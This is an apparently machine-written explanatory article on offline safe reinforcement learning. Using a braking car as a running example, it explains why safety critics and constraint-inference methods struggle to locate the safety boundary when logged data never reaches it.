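# Learning safe regions from logged data that never reaches the safety boundary

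## What is a feasible region, and how is it learned from logged data?

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a controller on recorded data alone and requires the controller to obey a safety rule when deployed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, which is the rule that picks an action in each situation. Trial and error is often unacceptable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a network controller, which cannot deliberately overload a production backbone to learn better routing. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed log, such as the telemetry of an autonomous vehicle or the decisions of human operators. The person or controller whose actions produced the log is called the behavior policy.

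The feasible region is the set of states from which at least one policy can avoid every future safety violation, where a state is a full description of the situation at one moment. The edge of this region is the safety boundary. A controller trained on logged data has to judge which states are inside the region, which is difficult mainly because even a very large log can contain no states near the boundary.

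Much of the field writes the safety rule as a budget. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual form, in which each step carries a cost and the policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost per run at or below a threshold. This constraint is soft because it can allow some violations. A car that hits a wall once in a hundred approaches, at a cost of 1 per crash, has an expected cost of 0.01 and satisfies any budget above that. A hard constraint allows no violations, so it requires h(s) ≤ 0 at every step of every run, where the violation function h(s) is above 0 if state s breaks the safety rule and at or below 0 if it does not.

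### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is approaching a wall and can brake at 8 m/s². Its state consists of its speed v and its distance d to the wall. We treat the face of the wall as a line painted on the road, so d is negative once the car passes it, and define h = −d. The failure set is the set of states that already break the safety rule, which here are the states where the car is past the line (h > 0).

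A car braking fully from speed v, in m/s, stops in v²/16 metres, so at 20 m/s it needs 25 m. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 24 m from a wall, the driver cannot avoid hitting it. Even with full braking, the car reaches the wall two seconds later at 4 m/s. Its state is safe-but-infeasible, meaning that it has not violated a safety constraint yet but cannot avoid violating one later. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give another example, in which a robot arm yanks up the bottom of an open bag of sweets. Nothing has spilled yet, but no later motion of the arm can prevent the spill.

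The feasibility value V_h(s) puts a number on this. It is the worst future value of h from state s under the best available policy:

V_h(s) = min over policies of ( max over future steps t of h(s_t) ), starting from s.

The feasible region is the set of states where V_h(s) ≤ 0. For the car, the best policy is to brake fully at once, which gives V_h = v²/16 − d. At v = 20 m/s and d = 30 m, the value is −5 because the car can stop 5 m short. At the same speed and d = 24 m, the value is +1, so the state is outside the feasible region.

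Each policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states from which it stays safe, and the largest feasible region is the union of these regions. The distinction matters for the driver who produced the log, who never needs more than 2 m/s² of braking and so keeps a distance of at least v²/4, or 100 m at 20 m/s. The log therefore contains no distances under 100 m at that speed and no hard stops at any speed.

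| Distance at 20 m/s | Breaks the rule now? | Can the car still avoid the wall? | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m or more | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25 to 100 m | No | Yes | No |
| 0 to 25 m | No | No (safe-but-infeasible) | No |
| Past the wall's face | Yes | No (failure set) | No |

The safety boundary, at 25 m, lies in the middle of the unlogged stretch. A learned region can be wrong there in either direction. Including the car at 24 m is false safety, the error of classing an infeasible state as feasible. A region that stops at 100 m excludes 75 m of usable road. This error, classing feasible states as infeasible, is called over-conservatism.

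### The feasible Bellman operator

V_h is defined over every policy and every future, so nobody can evaluate it directly from a log. The standard workaround comes from FISOR, a method introduced in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024). FISOR builds on reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that computes which states a system can be driven into or kept out of. Alongside V_h(s), it learns Q_h(s,a), the worst future h if the controller takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. Both are safety critics, learned functions that score states or actions by the future violation they lead to.

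Every step in the log supplies a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Training moves Q_h(s,a) toward the target

(1−γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), V_h(s′)}, where V_h(s′) = min over a′ of Q_h(s′,a′).

This rule is the feasible Bellman operator. It uses a maximum because the worst h from any state onward is the larger of the present h and the worst h that follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards along a run, so ten good steps can offset a bad one. The maximum instead carries a single violation back to earlier states in the run without safe steps diluting it. The minimum over a′ prevents one bad action from making a state infeasible, since a state is infeasible only if its best action still ends in a violation.

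The car at 24 m shows how the operator works. Under full braking, its distance to the wall at one-second intervals is 24, 8, 0 and then −1 m, where it comes to rest. The corresponding values of h are −24, −8, 0 and +1. Ignoring γ for now, we can work backward from the last state. The state at 0 m gets max{0, 1} = 1, the state at 8 m gets max{−8, 1} = 1, and the state at 24 m gets max{−24, 1} = 1. This agrees with v²/16 − d. The state at 24 m now has a positive value because of the later crash, even though the 24 m of road ahead is empty.

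The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, ensures that the recursion has only one solution. With γ = 1, a critic that returned 1,000 for every state would satisfy the recursion, because the maximum of h(s) and 1,000 is 1,000. A γ below 1 rules out such solutions by mixing in a little of h(s) at each step. This makes the operator a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the gap between any two candidate critics, so repeated application converges to the same solution from any starting point. As γ approaches 1, that solution approaches the true value.

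Discounting introduces a dangerous error in states that are safe now but infeasible, because the extra weight on the present h pulls the value toward "safe". With γ = 0.99, the car at 24 m gets a value of about 0.65 instead of 1, which still has the right sign. With γ = 0.9, it gets about −2.4, and the critic would wrongly classify the car as feasible. The further ahead the violation is, the closer γ must be to 1 to keep the sign right.

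### Reversed expectile regression

The operator takes the minimum of Q_h over all actions in the next state, but the log contains only some of those actions. A neural network still outputs a value for the others, such as braking at 8 m/s² when no driver in the data ever braked harder than 2 m/s². The data doesn't constrain these values, so some come out too low by accident, and the minimum selects them. The recursion then carries the error back to earlier states. Actions and states unlike anything in the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and Zheng and colleagues warn that querying OOD actions here can lead to severe underestimation of V_h, which makes dangerous states look safe.

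Their remedy is to train V_h as a separate network that only ever meets logged pairs of state and action. They borrowed the idea from implicit Q-learning, an earlier offline method that estimates the highest reward among logged actions, and turned it upside down to find the lowest violation. For each logged pair, let u = Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s). The loss is

|τ − 1(u > 0)| · u², with τ between 0.5 and 1,

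where 1(u > 0) equals 1 if u is positive and 0 otherwise. FISOR uses τ = 0.9. When a logged action scores worse than the current V_h(s), so that u is positive, its squared error gets a weight of 0.1. When a logged action scores better, the weight is 0.9. Safer actions therefore pull nine times as hard.

Suppose that in some state the log contains two actions equally often, one with Q_h = −5 and the other with Q_h = +3. An ordinary average would be −1. The loss above has its minimum at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 3 = −4.2, close to the better action's value. As τ approaches 1, the result approaches −5, the minimum over the logged actions. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls this result a lower expectile, a kind of lopsided average, of the logged actions' values. Training V_h never requires evaluating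 Q_h at an action outside the log.

The learned boundary depends on τ. In a toy navigation task, Zheng and colleagues found that smaller values of τ shrank the learned region, which they considered acceptable because a smaller region is more conservative. They also train two copies of Q_h and use the larger estimate, which adds some caution.

The method, though, estimates the best *logged* action, which may not be the best action available. The strongest braking in the car's log is 2 m/s², although the brakes can deliver four times that. Even if reversed expectile regression worked perfectly on this log, its result would not justify assuming stronger braking, so the largest region it could support is the driver's own, d ≥ v²/4.

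### From critic to controller

FISOR treats the states in the log differently according to the sign of V_h. In states it classes as feasible, the policy pursues reward, but only through actions with Q_h ≤ 0. In states it classes as infeasible, reward drops out of the objective and the policy minimises the worst future violation. The solution has a compact form. The new policy's probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to the behavior policy's probability multiplied by a weight w(s,a):

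- where V_h(s) ≤ 0, w = exp(α₁·A_r(s,a)) if Q_h(s,a) ≤ 0, and w = 0 otherwise;
- where V_h(s) > 0, w = exp(−α₂·A_h(s,a)).

Here A_r is the action's reward advantage, meaning how much the action's value exceeds the value of the state it is taken in. A_h is the same quantity computed from Q_h and V_h, and α₁ and α₂ set how strongly the weights favour better actions. The result is a weighted imitation of the behavior policy. Because the weight multiplies that policy's own probability, an action that never appears in the log keeps a probability of zero. A diffusion model, a generative network that turns random noise into an action in small steps, learns this weighted distribution. At run time it proposes 16 candidate actions, and the controller executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

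The separate value function, V_h, avoids a numerical problem that arises when a hard constraint is treated as a soft one with a budget of zero. Expected cost cannot go below zero, so a perfectly safe state has a value of exactly zero, and a network's estimate almost never equals exactly zero. V_h can take any real value, so its estimates can fall on either side of zero. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the feasibility value with a cost value on eight simulated tasks, reward fell on all eight (on CarRun, from 0.73 to −0.33 on a normalised scale), because the estimated infeasible region had become large and inaccurate. Costs also rose on six of the eight tasks.

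FISOR was the only one of seven methods that kept its safety cost within the limit on all 26 tasks. With costs scaled so that the limit is 1, it averaged 0.35, 0.10 and 0.25 in three families of tasks, while plain imitation of the logged data averaged 6.05, 10.58 and 3.21. FISOR was trained under a hard constraint, but its average costs were still above zero, and the tests allowed 5 or 10 units of cost per run. Removing the half of the objective that covers infeasible states raised the cost on the CarButton1 task from 0.26 to 4.61, which suggests that these controllers do enter states they class as infeasible and need to be trained to leave them.

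The method has held up reasonably well. *DexDICE* (2026), a study of learning from separate sets of safe and skilled demonstrations, reports a rerun of FISOR with the true costs, which met the cost limit on 34 of 38 tasks. Keswani and colleagues kept FISOR's critic unchanged and replaced only the policy, mainly to generate actions in a single pass and to make the policy less sensitive to errors in the critics.

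Feasibility classifiers and barrier functions are two other common ways to represent the region. A feasibility classifier predicts only whether a state is in the region, whereas FISOR also estimates how bad the worst violation would be. A barrier function marks a safe set by its sign, as V_h does, but also limits how fast its value may change, and that limit determines which actions the controller may take.

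### Why logs stop short of the boundary

All of this depends on the log containing examples where h is above 0. Without them, the operator has no violation to propagate backward, and real logs often contain too few.

Logs most often lack data near the safety boundary because good operators seldom go there. The better the operator, the less information the log contains about where the boundary is. Collecting the missing cases is rarely an option. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* that doing so in driving or robot manipulation is likely to harm the machine or its surroundings.

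Interventions prevent violations that would otherwise have appeared in the log. Xue and colleagues describe robot data collection in which someone halts the run whenever the robot is about to collide. The last recorded state breaks no rule, although inertia would have carried the robot into the obstacle a moment later. This gap is particularly awkward because the log contains a safe-but-infeasible state without the violation that would have identified it.

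People also delete bad runs, which makes sense for imitation. Liu and colleagues compared a controller that imitates a whole dataset with one that imitates only the runs within the cost budget. Across 21 robot tasks, removing the over-budget runs cut the average cost from 3.03 times the budget to 0.75 times, but also reduced reward from 0.46 to 0.34. For a safety critic, however, deleting these runs removes most of the examples of failure it would learn from.

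*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) includes demonstrations in which the agent intentionally breaks the constraint, so that the learner can find the limits of the safe set. Almost nobody running a factory or a fleet of cars has logs of deliberate violations.

The field's main benchmark is much more like those deliberate demonstrations than like the cautious driver's log. DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023, holds more than 75,000 simulated runs across 38 tasks: 21 with simulated robots in Safety-Gymnasium, 8 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 9 in the driving simulator MetaDrive. To get varied data, the team trained safe reinforcement learning algorithms while gradually raising or lowering the permitted cost, kept the policies random enough to keep exploring, and then thinned out runs with similar total cost and total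 reward. The per-task counts in *DexDICE* add up to 43,663 runs over the cost threshold out of 76,093, or about 57 percent. The share ranges from 13 percent in one of the driving tasks to 81 percent in PointCircle1, where a simple robot circles inside a bounded area. Even the remaining runs may contain some violations, since they only had to stay under the threshold.

DSRL also records costs rather than a graded h, so FISOR uses only two values, −1 for a safe state and 25 for a violation. That was evidently enough with more than half the runs over the limit. But so much unsafe data makes a boundary easier to learn, so FISOR's results on DSRL give little evidence of how it would perform on logs like the driver's. When Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from 17 of these tasks, FISOR exceeded the cost limit on every one.

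## Can safe data alone show where the boundary lies?

Safe data alone cannot show where the safety boundary lies, because many different feasible regions are consistent with the same safe log. For example, the driver who never brakes harder than 2 m/s² would produce the same log in four cars whose maximum braking is 2, 4, 8 and 20 m/s², because all four respond in the same way to gentle braking. But at 20 m/s, the boundary would be 100, 50, 25 and 10 m from the wall, respectively.

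The log sets a minimum size for the region. If the car passed through a state and the run then ended safely, the driver's actions from that state were a safe continuation, so the state is feasible. This reasoning doesn't apply to the last states of a run that someone halted. The log alone can't show whether states the driver never visited are feasible.

More drives of the same kind fill in gaps inside the region the driver already covers, but they don't extend that region or help locate the safety boundary. The probability of a log depends on how likely the driver was to choose each recorded action and how likely the car was to respond as it did. Both probabilities are the same for all four cars at every recorded state, so the log is equally probable under each car. The ratio between any two of these log probabilities is therefore 1, and it stays 1 after a million more drives. Someone who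 thought 25 m twice as likely as 50 m before reading the log should still think so afterwards.

### A missing rule and missing dynamics

In this example, the learner knows where the wall is but not how hard the car can brake. In general, the boundary depends on the rule, which defines the failure set, and the dynamics, which describe how the system moves in response to each action. Either can be unknown. The table shows which distances the driver's log supports at 20 m/s, assuming the driver has sometimes crept up to the wall and stopped there.

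| What the learner knows | Smallest region consistent with the log | Largest region consistent with the log |
|---|---|---|
| Wall and brakes | 25 m or more | 25 m or more |
| Wall only | 100 m or more | Any distance short of the wall |
| Brakes only | 25 m or more, if the rule depends on position alone | Everything, including past the wall's face |
| Neither | The recorded states | Everything |

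With only the wall known, the log proves that 100 m is enough but sets no limit on how good the brakes might be.

Even if we know only how the car brakes, the log can show that some states nobody tried are safe. The driver has crept over every position up to the wall's face, so those positions are safe. A car 25 m away at 20 m/s can stop within that stretch, so it is safe too. If the driver had always stopped at least 3 m short, the shortest distance proven safe at 20 m/s would be 28 m. This inference fails if the rule also depends on speed, as a rule against tailgating does, because such a rule could forbid 25 m at 20 m/s and still allow a slow approach. The log also doesn't prove that the wall's face is a limit, because a driver who stopped there for some other reason would have left the same record.

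FISOR's critic handles the case where the dynamics are unknown but the cost labels in the log supply the safety rule. Inverse constraint learning, a separate family of methods, tries to infer an unknown rule from the behaviour of people who obeyed it.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 Mark Gold proved a limit on learning from positive examples that resembles the driver's problem. He asked whether a learner who sees only correct sentences can work out which language they come from. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives the formal result, in which a language is a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless list that includes every sentence of the language at least once and nothing from outside it, and guesses the language after each sentence. It identifies the language if, from some point on, all its guesses are correct. Suppose a class of languages contains an infinite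 sequence L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each strictly larger than the one before, together with their union, L∞. Gold's theorem states that no learner can identify every language in such a class from every possible list.

The proof constructs a list that defeats any given learner. The list starts with sentences from L₁ until the learner settles on L₁, then adds sentences from L₂ until the learner settles on L₂, and so on. If the learner keeps changing its guess forever, the list covers L∞ and the learner never settles on it. If the learner stops changing its guess, the rest of the list can come from a language it isn't guessing, so it stays wrong forever. However, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that a learner that sees both positive and negative examples can identify languages from these classes.

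Safe regions for the car can form a class of this kind. Let region n contain all distances of at least 25 + 75/n metres at 20 m/s, so the boundaries are at 100 m, 62.5 m, 50 m and so on. The union of these regions is every distance above 25 m. If we restrict distances to fractions, so that a list can include them all, Gold's theorem applies and no learner that sees only safe states can always find the right region.

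The analogy is imperfect because Gold's theorem sets a stricter standard than a controller needs to meet. Johnson argues that the theorem reveals little about how children learn, partly because it requires an exact answer on every list, however strange. For the car, a boundary correct to the nearest metre would be enough. There are only 76 whole-metre boundaries from 25 to 100 m, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) point out in *Language Generation in the Limit* that a learner can identify any language from a finite collection. The car's learner could start by guessing 100 m and move the boundary inward whenever a closer safe state appeared in the data.

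That strategy works only because Gold's learner eventually sees every member of the set. The cautious driver's log never includes 60 m at 20 m/s, so the learner would stay at 100 m however long the log grows. From this log it could not distinguish even two candidates, such as 25 m and 100 m, which would be easy with the data in Gold's model.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that, for any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce only new valid sentences if it doesn't have to identify the language, though the sentences may come from an ever narrower part of it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that producing sentences requires only a safe subset of the language, while identifying the language requires its complete boundary. A controller can likewise stay inside the feasible region without knowing where it ends, but it will be over-conservative.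 However, the proof allows the learner any finite number of errors before it produces only valid sentences, and for a controller on a road, each error could be a crash.

The absence of close approaches to the boundary is informative only if we assume something about who produced the data and why. Without such an assumption, the theorem still applies because, as Johnson explains, it covers every learner, including those that draw conclusions from that absence.

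### Untaken shortcuts as evidence

People's choices depend on the rules they are obeying, so safe data can contain evidence about the boundary. If everyone crossing a room walks in a long curve around the middle of the floor, there is probably something in the middle. The argument that a million more drives would change nothing relied on the driver's choices being unrelated to the boundary. Inverse constraint learning infers the rule from the demonstrator's choices. It usually needs the demonstrator's reward function, because it has to work out what the demonstrator would have done without the rule.

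An early method, from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) by Chou, Berenson and Ozay, divides the space into cells and marks every cell on a demonstrated path as safe. It then generates better-scoring paths that the demonstrator could have taken. Each must pass through at least one unsafe cell, since otherwise the demonstrator would have preferred it. Usually many sets of unsafe cells satisfy these conditions.

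Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the candidates by probability. They model the demonstrator as someone who usually, but not always, picks high-reward paths. Under a constraint C, the probability of an allowed path ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C), where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over all paths that C allows.

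A forbidden path has probability zero. The rewards of the recorded paths are fixed, so the only way to make those paths more probable is to shrink Z(C). The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible from unrecorded paths without forbidding any recorded path.

Suppose that a direct path across the room has e^R = 8 and that a left and a right detour have e^R = 1 each, so Z = 10. Five people cross, and all take a detour. Each recorded detour has a probability of 0.1 if there is no rule and 0.5 if the direct path is forbidden. The five recordings are therefore 5⁵, or 3,125, times as probable if the direct path is forbidden, and each further detour multiplies the odds by 5. More data now helps, because people's choices have different probabilities under the candidate rules.

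Maximizing likelihood in this way can also produce constraints that are too strict. If all five people went left, forbidding the right detour as well would double the probability of each recording again. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any constraint is allowed, the best-scoring one always forbids every combination of state and action missing from the demonstrations, which is the most conservative answer consistent with them. They therefore consider only simple constraints, each forbidding a single state, action or feature of the environment. They add these one at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the match between predicted and recorded paths.

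The method was tested on a simulated 9-by-9 grid and on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The volunteers' reward function was learned from walks without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and marked three others by mistake. On the grid, it failed to detect that moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden, because the goal lay to the right and demonstrations would rarely have included that move even if it were allowed. A new task might make the move attractive, and the learned constraints would wrongly treat it as safe. The method also needs an accurate reward function and model of the environment, and every demonstration must obey the rule, because a single recorded violation rules out the correct constraint.

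In optimal control theory, demonstrations carry information about a limit only where they reach it. Let c ≤ 0 be the unknown limit and λ ≥ 0 its multiplier, which measures how much the demonstrator would gain from relaxing the limit slightly. At an optimum, λ·c = 0 (complementary slackness). If the demonstrator stays clear of the limit, c is below 0, so λ must be 0 and the limit drops out of the optimality equations.

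Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, build on these conditions but do not require known dynamics. They fit a model of the dynamics to the safe demonstrations, use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treat that behaviour as infeasible. In simulated robot tasks, this recovered constraints better than earlier offline methods, whose data could include violations. But the method assumes locally optimal demonstrators and, in its main version, a known reward. Its training loss also pulls the learned constraint toward zero at the demonstrated states, in effect assuming that the demonstrators worked close to the limit. With a log like the driver's, a model fitted to braking of up to 2 m/s² also has to extrapolate to predict what harder braking would do, so it may be wrong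 about which shortcuts were available.

Demonstrations of several tasks help, because experts with different goals run up against different parts of the boundary. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, call the single-task problem "rather ill-posed", since nothing decides between two constraints that differ only where the expert never goes. They train one policy per task against a shared constraint, which is chosen to penalise those policies as much as possible relative to the experts. They also show that determining the constraint uniquely takes as many distinct optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action, or 648 for a 9-by-9 grid with eight moves. The constraint must hold back every expert, and no expert's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal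 for realistic problems. For a single task, they instead guarantee a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and is nearly as safe. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) makes better use of each demonstration by choosing start and goal states where the constraint is most uncertain.

### Which boundary does the inferred constraint describe?

The driver's rule is "don't hit the wall", but *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfect method would recover the backward reachable tube rather than the position of the wall. The tube is everything outside the feasible region (the failure set plus the safe-but-infeasible states), allowing for worst-case disturbances such as wind.

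They first show that demonstrations cannot distinguish the failure set from the tube. Suppose one driver is told never to hit the wall, and another is told never to get closer to it than v²/16. A driver who obeys the second instruction also obeys the first, and the reverse is true because a car closer than v²/16 will hit the wall whatever it does next. The two instructions therefore permit exactly the same behaviour, so the best policy is the same under both.

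Their second result is that an ideal learner infers the tube. The learner compares how often an unconstrained policy and the expert visit each state, and scores the state by

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_free(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

where ρ is the frequency of visits. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert visits every feasible state at least occasionally, the states with infinite scores are exactly the tube. For anyone who wants the feasible region this is good news, because the method goes directly to the safety boundary without first locating the failure set.

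However, the proof gets this coverage by assuming an expert who acts randomly enough to reach every feasible state, so in effect it assumes that the data already extends to the safety boundary. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest combining demonstrations from many tasks. The same formula, applied to the cautious driver's data, gives an infinite score to everything under 100 m.

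Qadri and colleagues simulated a car-like robot steering around a circular obstacle, with about 200 combinations of start and goal. One version of the robot had about twice the control range of the other. The learned constraints resembled the tubes they had computed separately, and they attribute the errors to places that the experts rarely visited. For the more agile robot, the tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They think this is why earlier work, which mostly used agile systems, appeared to recover the failure set itself.

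A learned tube is specific to the machine that produced the demonstrations. A truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a boundary learned from truck drivers would keep the car 25 m farther from the wall than necessary. Using the car's boundary for the truck would be worse, because a truck 30 m from the wall would appear able to stop but would hit it. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them avoid, which should approximate the failure set.

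### The merely cautious driver

All these inferences can fail when a demonstrator had some other reason for avoiding a state. Suppose the learner knows that the car can brake at 8 m/s² and assumes that the driver wants to arrive as soon as possible. From 100 m away at 20 m/s, the driver brakes gently and takes 10 seconds to reach the wall. Holding the speed for 75 m and then braking fully would take 6.25 seconds. Because the driver takes 3.75 seconds longer than necessary on every approach, the learner can explain the delay only by a rule against being closer than v²/4 metres at speed v. It would infer a boundary at 100 m for a speed of 20 m/s and become more confident in it with more drives.

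If the learner's reward function includes comfort, gentle braking needs no further explanation. The learner then has no reason to infer a rule between 25 and 100 m, and the log is again uninformative in that range. The inferred boundary depends on what the learner assumes the driver wanted, and the learner can't determine from these drives alone whether the driver was cautious or constrained.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, compare the expert with a reference controller that ignores safety. They note that if the expert departs from that controller for reasons unrelated to safety, their method learns to forbid safe states. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, make a stronger assumption, treating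 the expert's data as safe and the learner's own as unsafe. In one simulation without obstacles, they counted every state missing from the expert's data as unsafe, and their method drew a boundary around the expert's route, as intended.

### What can safe demonstrations guarantee?

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, identify safe policies without inferring the demonstrators' rewards. They assume that every demonstrator kept within some unknown cost budgets, and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. They describe each demonstrator's policy by its expected feature totals. Because costs are weighted sums, averaging two safe policies' totals also averages their costs, so a policy with the averaged totals is within budget too. Any policy whose totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators'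 totals, meaning the set of all their weighted averages, is therefore safe. This guarantee holds even if the demonstrators drove badly, as long as they stayed within the budgets.

Suppose the features are hard stops and minutes of speeding, and two safe drivers average (2, 0) and (0, 4) per trip. A policy that averages (1, 2) is safe whatever the budgets are, but one that averages (2, 4) may not be. For example, if each hard stop uses 2 units of a 4-unit budget and each minute of speeding uses 1, both drivers use exactly 4 units and the second policy uses 8.

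The hull contains mixtures of whole policies, not averages of states. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, averaging their positions would put the car at the tree. A mixture of their policies instead picks one of the two routes at random, which is safe.

Lindner and colleagues also proved that the hull is the largest region that can be guaranteed safe. For every policy outside it, there are rewards and costs under which all the demonstrations were optimal and that policy breaks the rule. The ambiguity in the car example is a case of this. If the features count visits to each state, a mixture of the driver's recorded runs never enters a state missing from all of them, so the guaranteed region at 20 m/s still ends at 100 m.

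Coarser features allow more generalisation, since a policy can enter new states if its feature totals stay within the hull. Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted in this way can only repeat what the experts did and may do very badly on a new task. The driving experiments partly counter this objection, because a controller that had learned the constraints from left and right turns at a simulated intersection also drove straight ahead safely. Matching the best safe policies took more data, about 200 demonstrations in the driving simulator. When the optimiser found no policy inside the hull, a default controller kept the vehicle stopped before the intersection.

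The guarantee fails if some demonstrations were unsafe or if the features leave out something that matters to safety. It also applies to expected totals, so with a budget above zero it permits occasional violations. A hull built from similar demonstrations stays small. The proof that it eventually contains the best safe policy assumes that the demonstrators had varied goals and performed nearly optimally within the limits.

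## Why do learned critics call dangerous states safe?

We can't tell from a log with no violations whether the states outside it are safe, but a neural network outputs a value for any state it receives. Training on such a log pushes the critic's value below zero at every logged state, and there are no examples at other states to push it back up.

### A perfect fit to the wrong answer

FISOR labels a safe state −1 and a violation 25. The car that brakes fully at 24 m therefore gets −1 at 24, 8 and 0 m, and 25 once it is past the line. With γ = 0.99, the feasible Bellman operator works backward from 25 for the last state to 24.7 at 0 m, 24.5 at 8 m and 24.2 at 24 m, so the critic correctly classes the car at 24 m as infeasible. But if someone halts this run at 8 m, the log contains only two labels of −1 and nothing to show that the car would have crashed.

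Now suppose that every state in the log has h = −1. A critic with Q_h = −1 and V_h = −1 everywhere then fits the log perfectly. The target for every recorded step is

(1−γ)·(−1) + γ·max{−1, −1} = −1,

which already equals Q_h, so the squared error is zero. The loss for V_h is zero too, because u = Q_h − V_h = 0 for every logged pair. Neither loss can go below zero, so more training can't improve on this solution. A network can represent it exactly by setting its final weights to 0 and its final bias to −1.

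No other solution exists on the logged pairs. Let M be the largest Q_h among them. V_h(s′) is a weighted average of logged Q_h values, so it is at most M, and no target exceeds −(1−γ) + γ·max{−1, M}. If M were above −1, then M ≤ −(1−γ) + γM, which simplifies to M ≤ −1, a contradiction. No target can be below −1 either. This argument does not cover the last state of a run, where the log has no action to train V_h on. The network's output there depends on the values it learned at similar states, which are also about −1.

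A graded h, such as the car's −d, would give values that vary from state to state, but the same bound applies, with the largest h in the log in place of −1. No logged state therefore gets a value above 0.

A feasibility classifier fails for a simpler reason, which is that the log contains no infeasible examples. Let p(s) be its predicted probability that state s is infeasible. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, adds −log(1 − p(s)) for each example labelled feasible and −log p(s) for each one labelled infeasible. Without infeasible examples, only the −log(1 − p(s)) terms remain, and pushing p(s) to zero everywhere minimises them. The resulting classifier is 100 percent accurate on the log, including any part held back for testing. Engineers often handle a rare class by giving its errors more weight, but this has no effect when the log contains no examples of that class.

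Even a barrier function can collapse to a constant of −1. This constant marks every state as safe, and it satisfies the limit on the function's rate of change because it never changes.

The collapse disables nearly all the safety machinery in FISOR's controller, leaving an ordinary offline method for maximising reward. The half of the objective that covers infeasible states never applies, and no action fails the test Q_h ≤ 0. The weight on every action reduces to exp(α₁·A_r(s,a)), which depends only on reward. If α₁ is 3, raising an action's reward advantage by 1 multiplies its weight by about 20. Picking the candidate action with the lowest Q_h at run time doesn't help, because the scores now differ only by the network's approximation error.

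### Drift toward the average label

The derivation determines the critic's values only at logged states. Once the controller leaves those states, its safety depends on how the network extrapolates. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions often drift toward a constant as its inputs become less like its training data. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. For a network trained with squared error, the optimal constant solution is the average training label.

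They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with several types of network and three loss functions. They typically trained on one kind of image, such as clean photographs, and tested on another, such as noisy photographs or sketches. The easier it was to tell the test set from the training set, the closer the predictions came to the constant.

Kang and colleagues propose that a trained layer responds mainly to the patterns that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs match those patterns less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. When they calculated the output from the biases alone, it was close to the optimal constant.

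For a critic trained on a safe log, the average label is −1, so this drift leads to "feasible". A few violations wouldn't change that. If a share p of logged pairs had Q_h = 25 and the rest had −1, the average would be 26p − 1, which is positive only if p is above about 4 percent. For V_h, the constant that minimizes the loss is positive only if p is above about 26 percent, because the loss weights low values nine times as heavily as high ones. Kang and colleagues did not test that loss, so it is uncertain whether networks trained with it drift in the same way.

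The drift helps when the average label leads to a cautious choice. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each answer about an image: 1 for the right class out of ten, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any given class was −3.5, so as the images became noisier, the predictions moved toward −3.5 and the system abstained more often. A standard classifier, trained on data where abstaining was never the correct answer, almost never abstained. A critic trained on safe data resembles the standard classifier because it also defaults to the risky answer.

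Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Images constructed to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions further from the constant. Speckled noise in photographs had the same effect on a network that estimates age. The researchers suspect this network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles.

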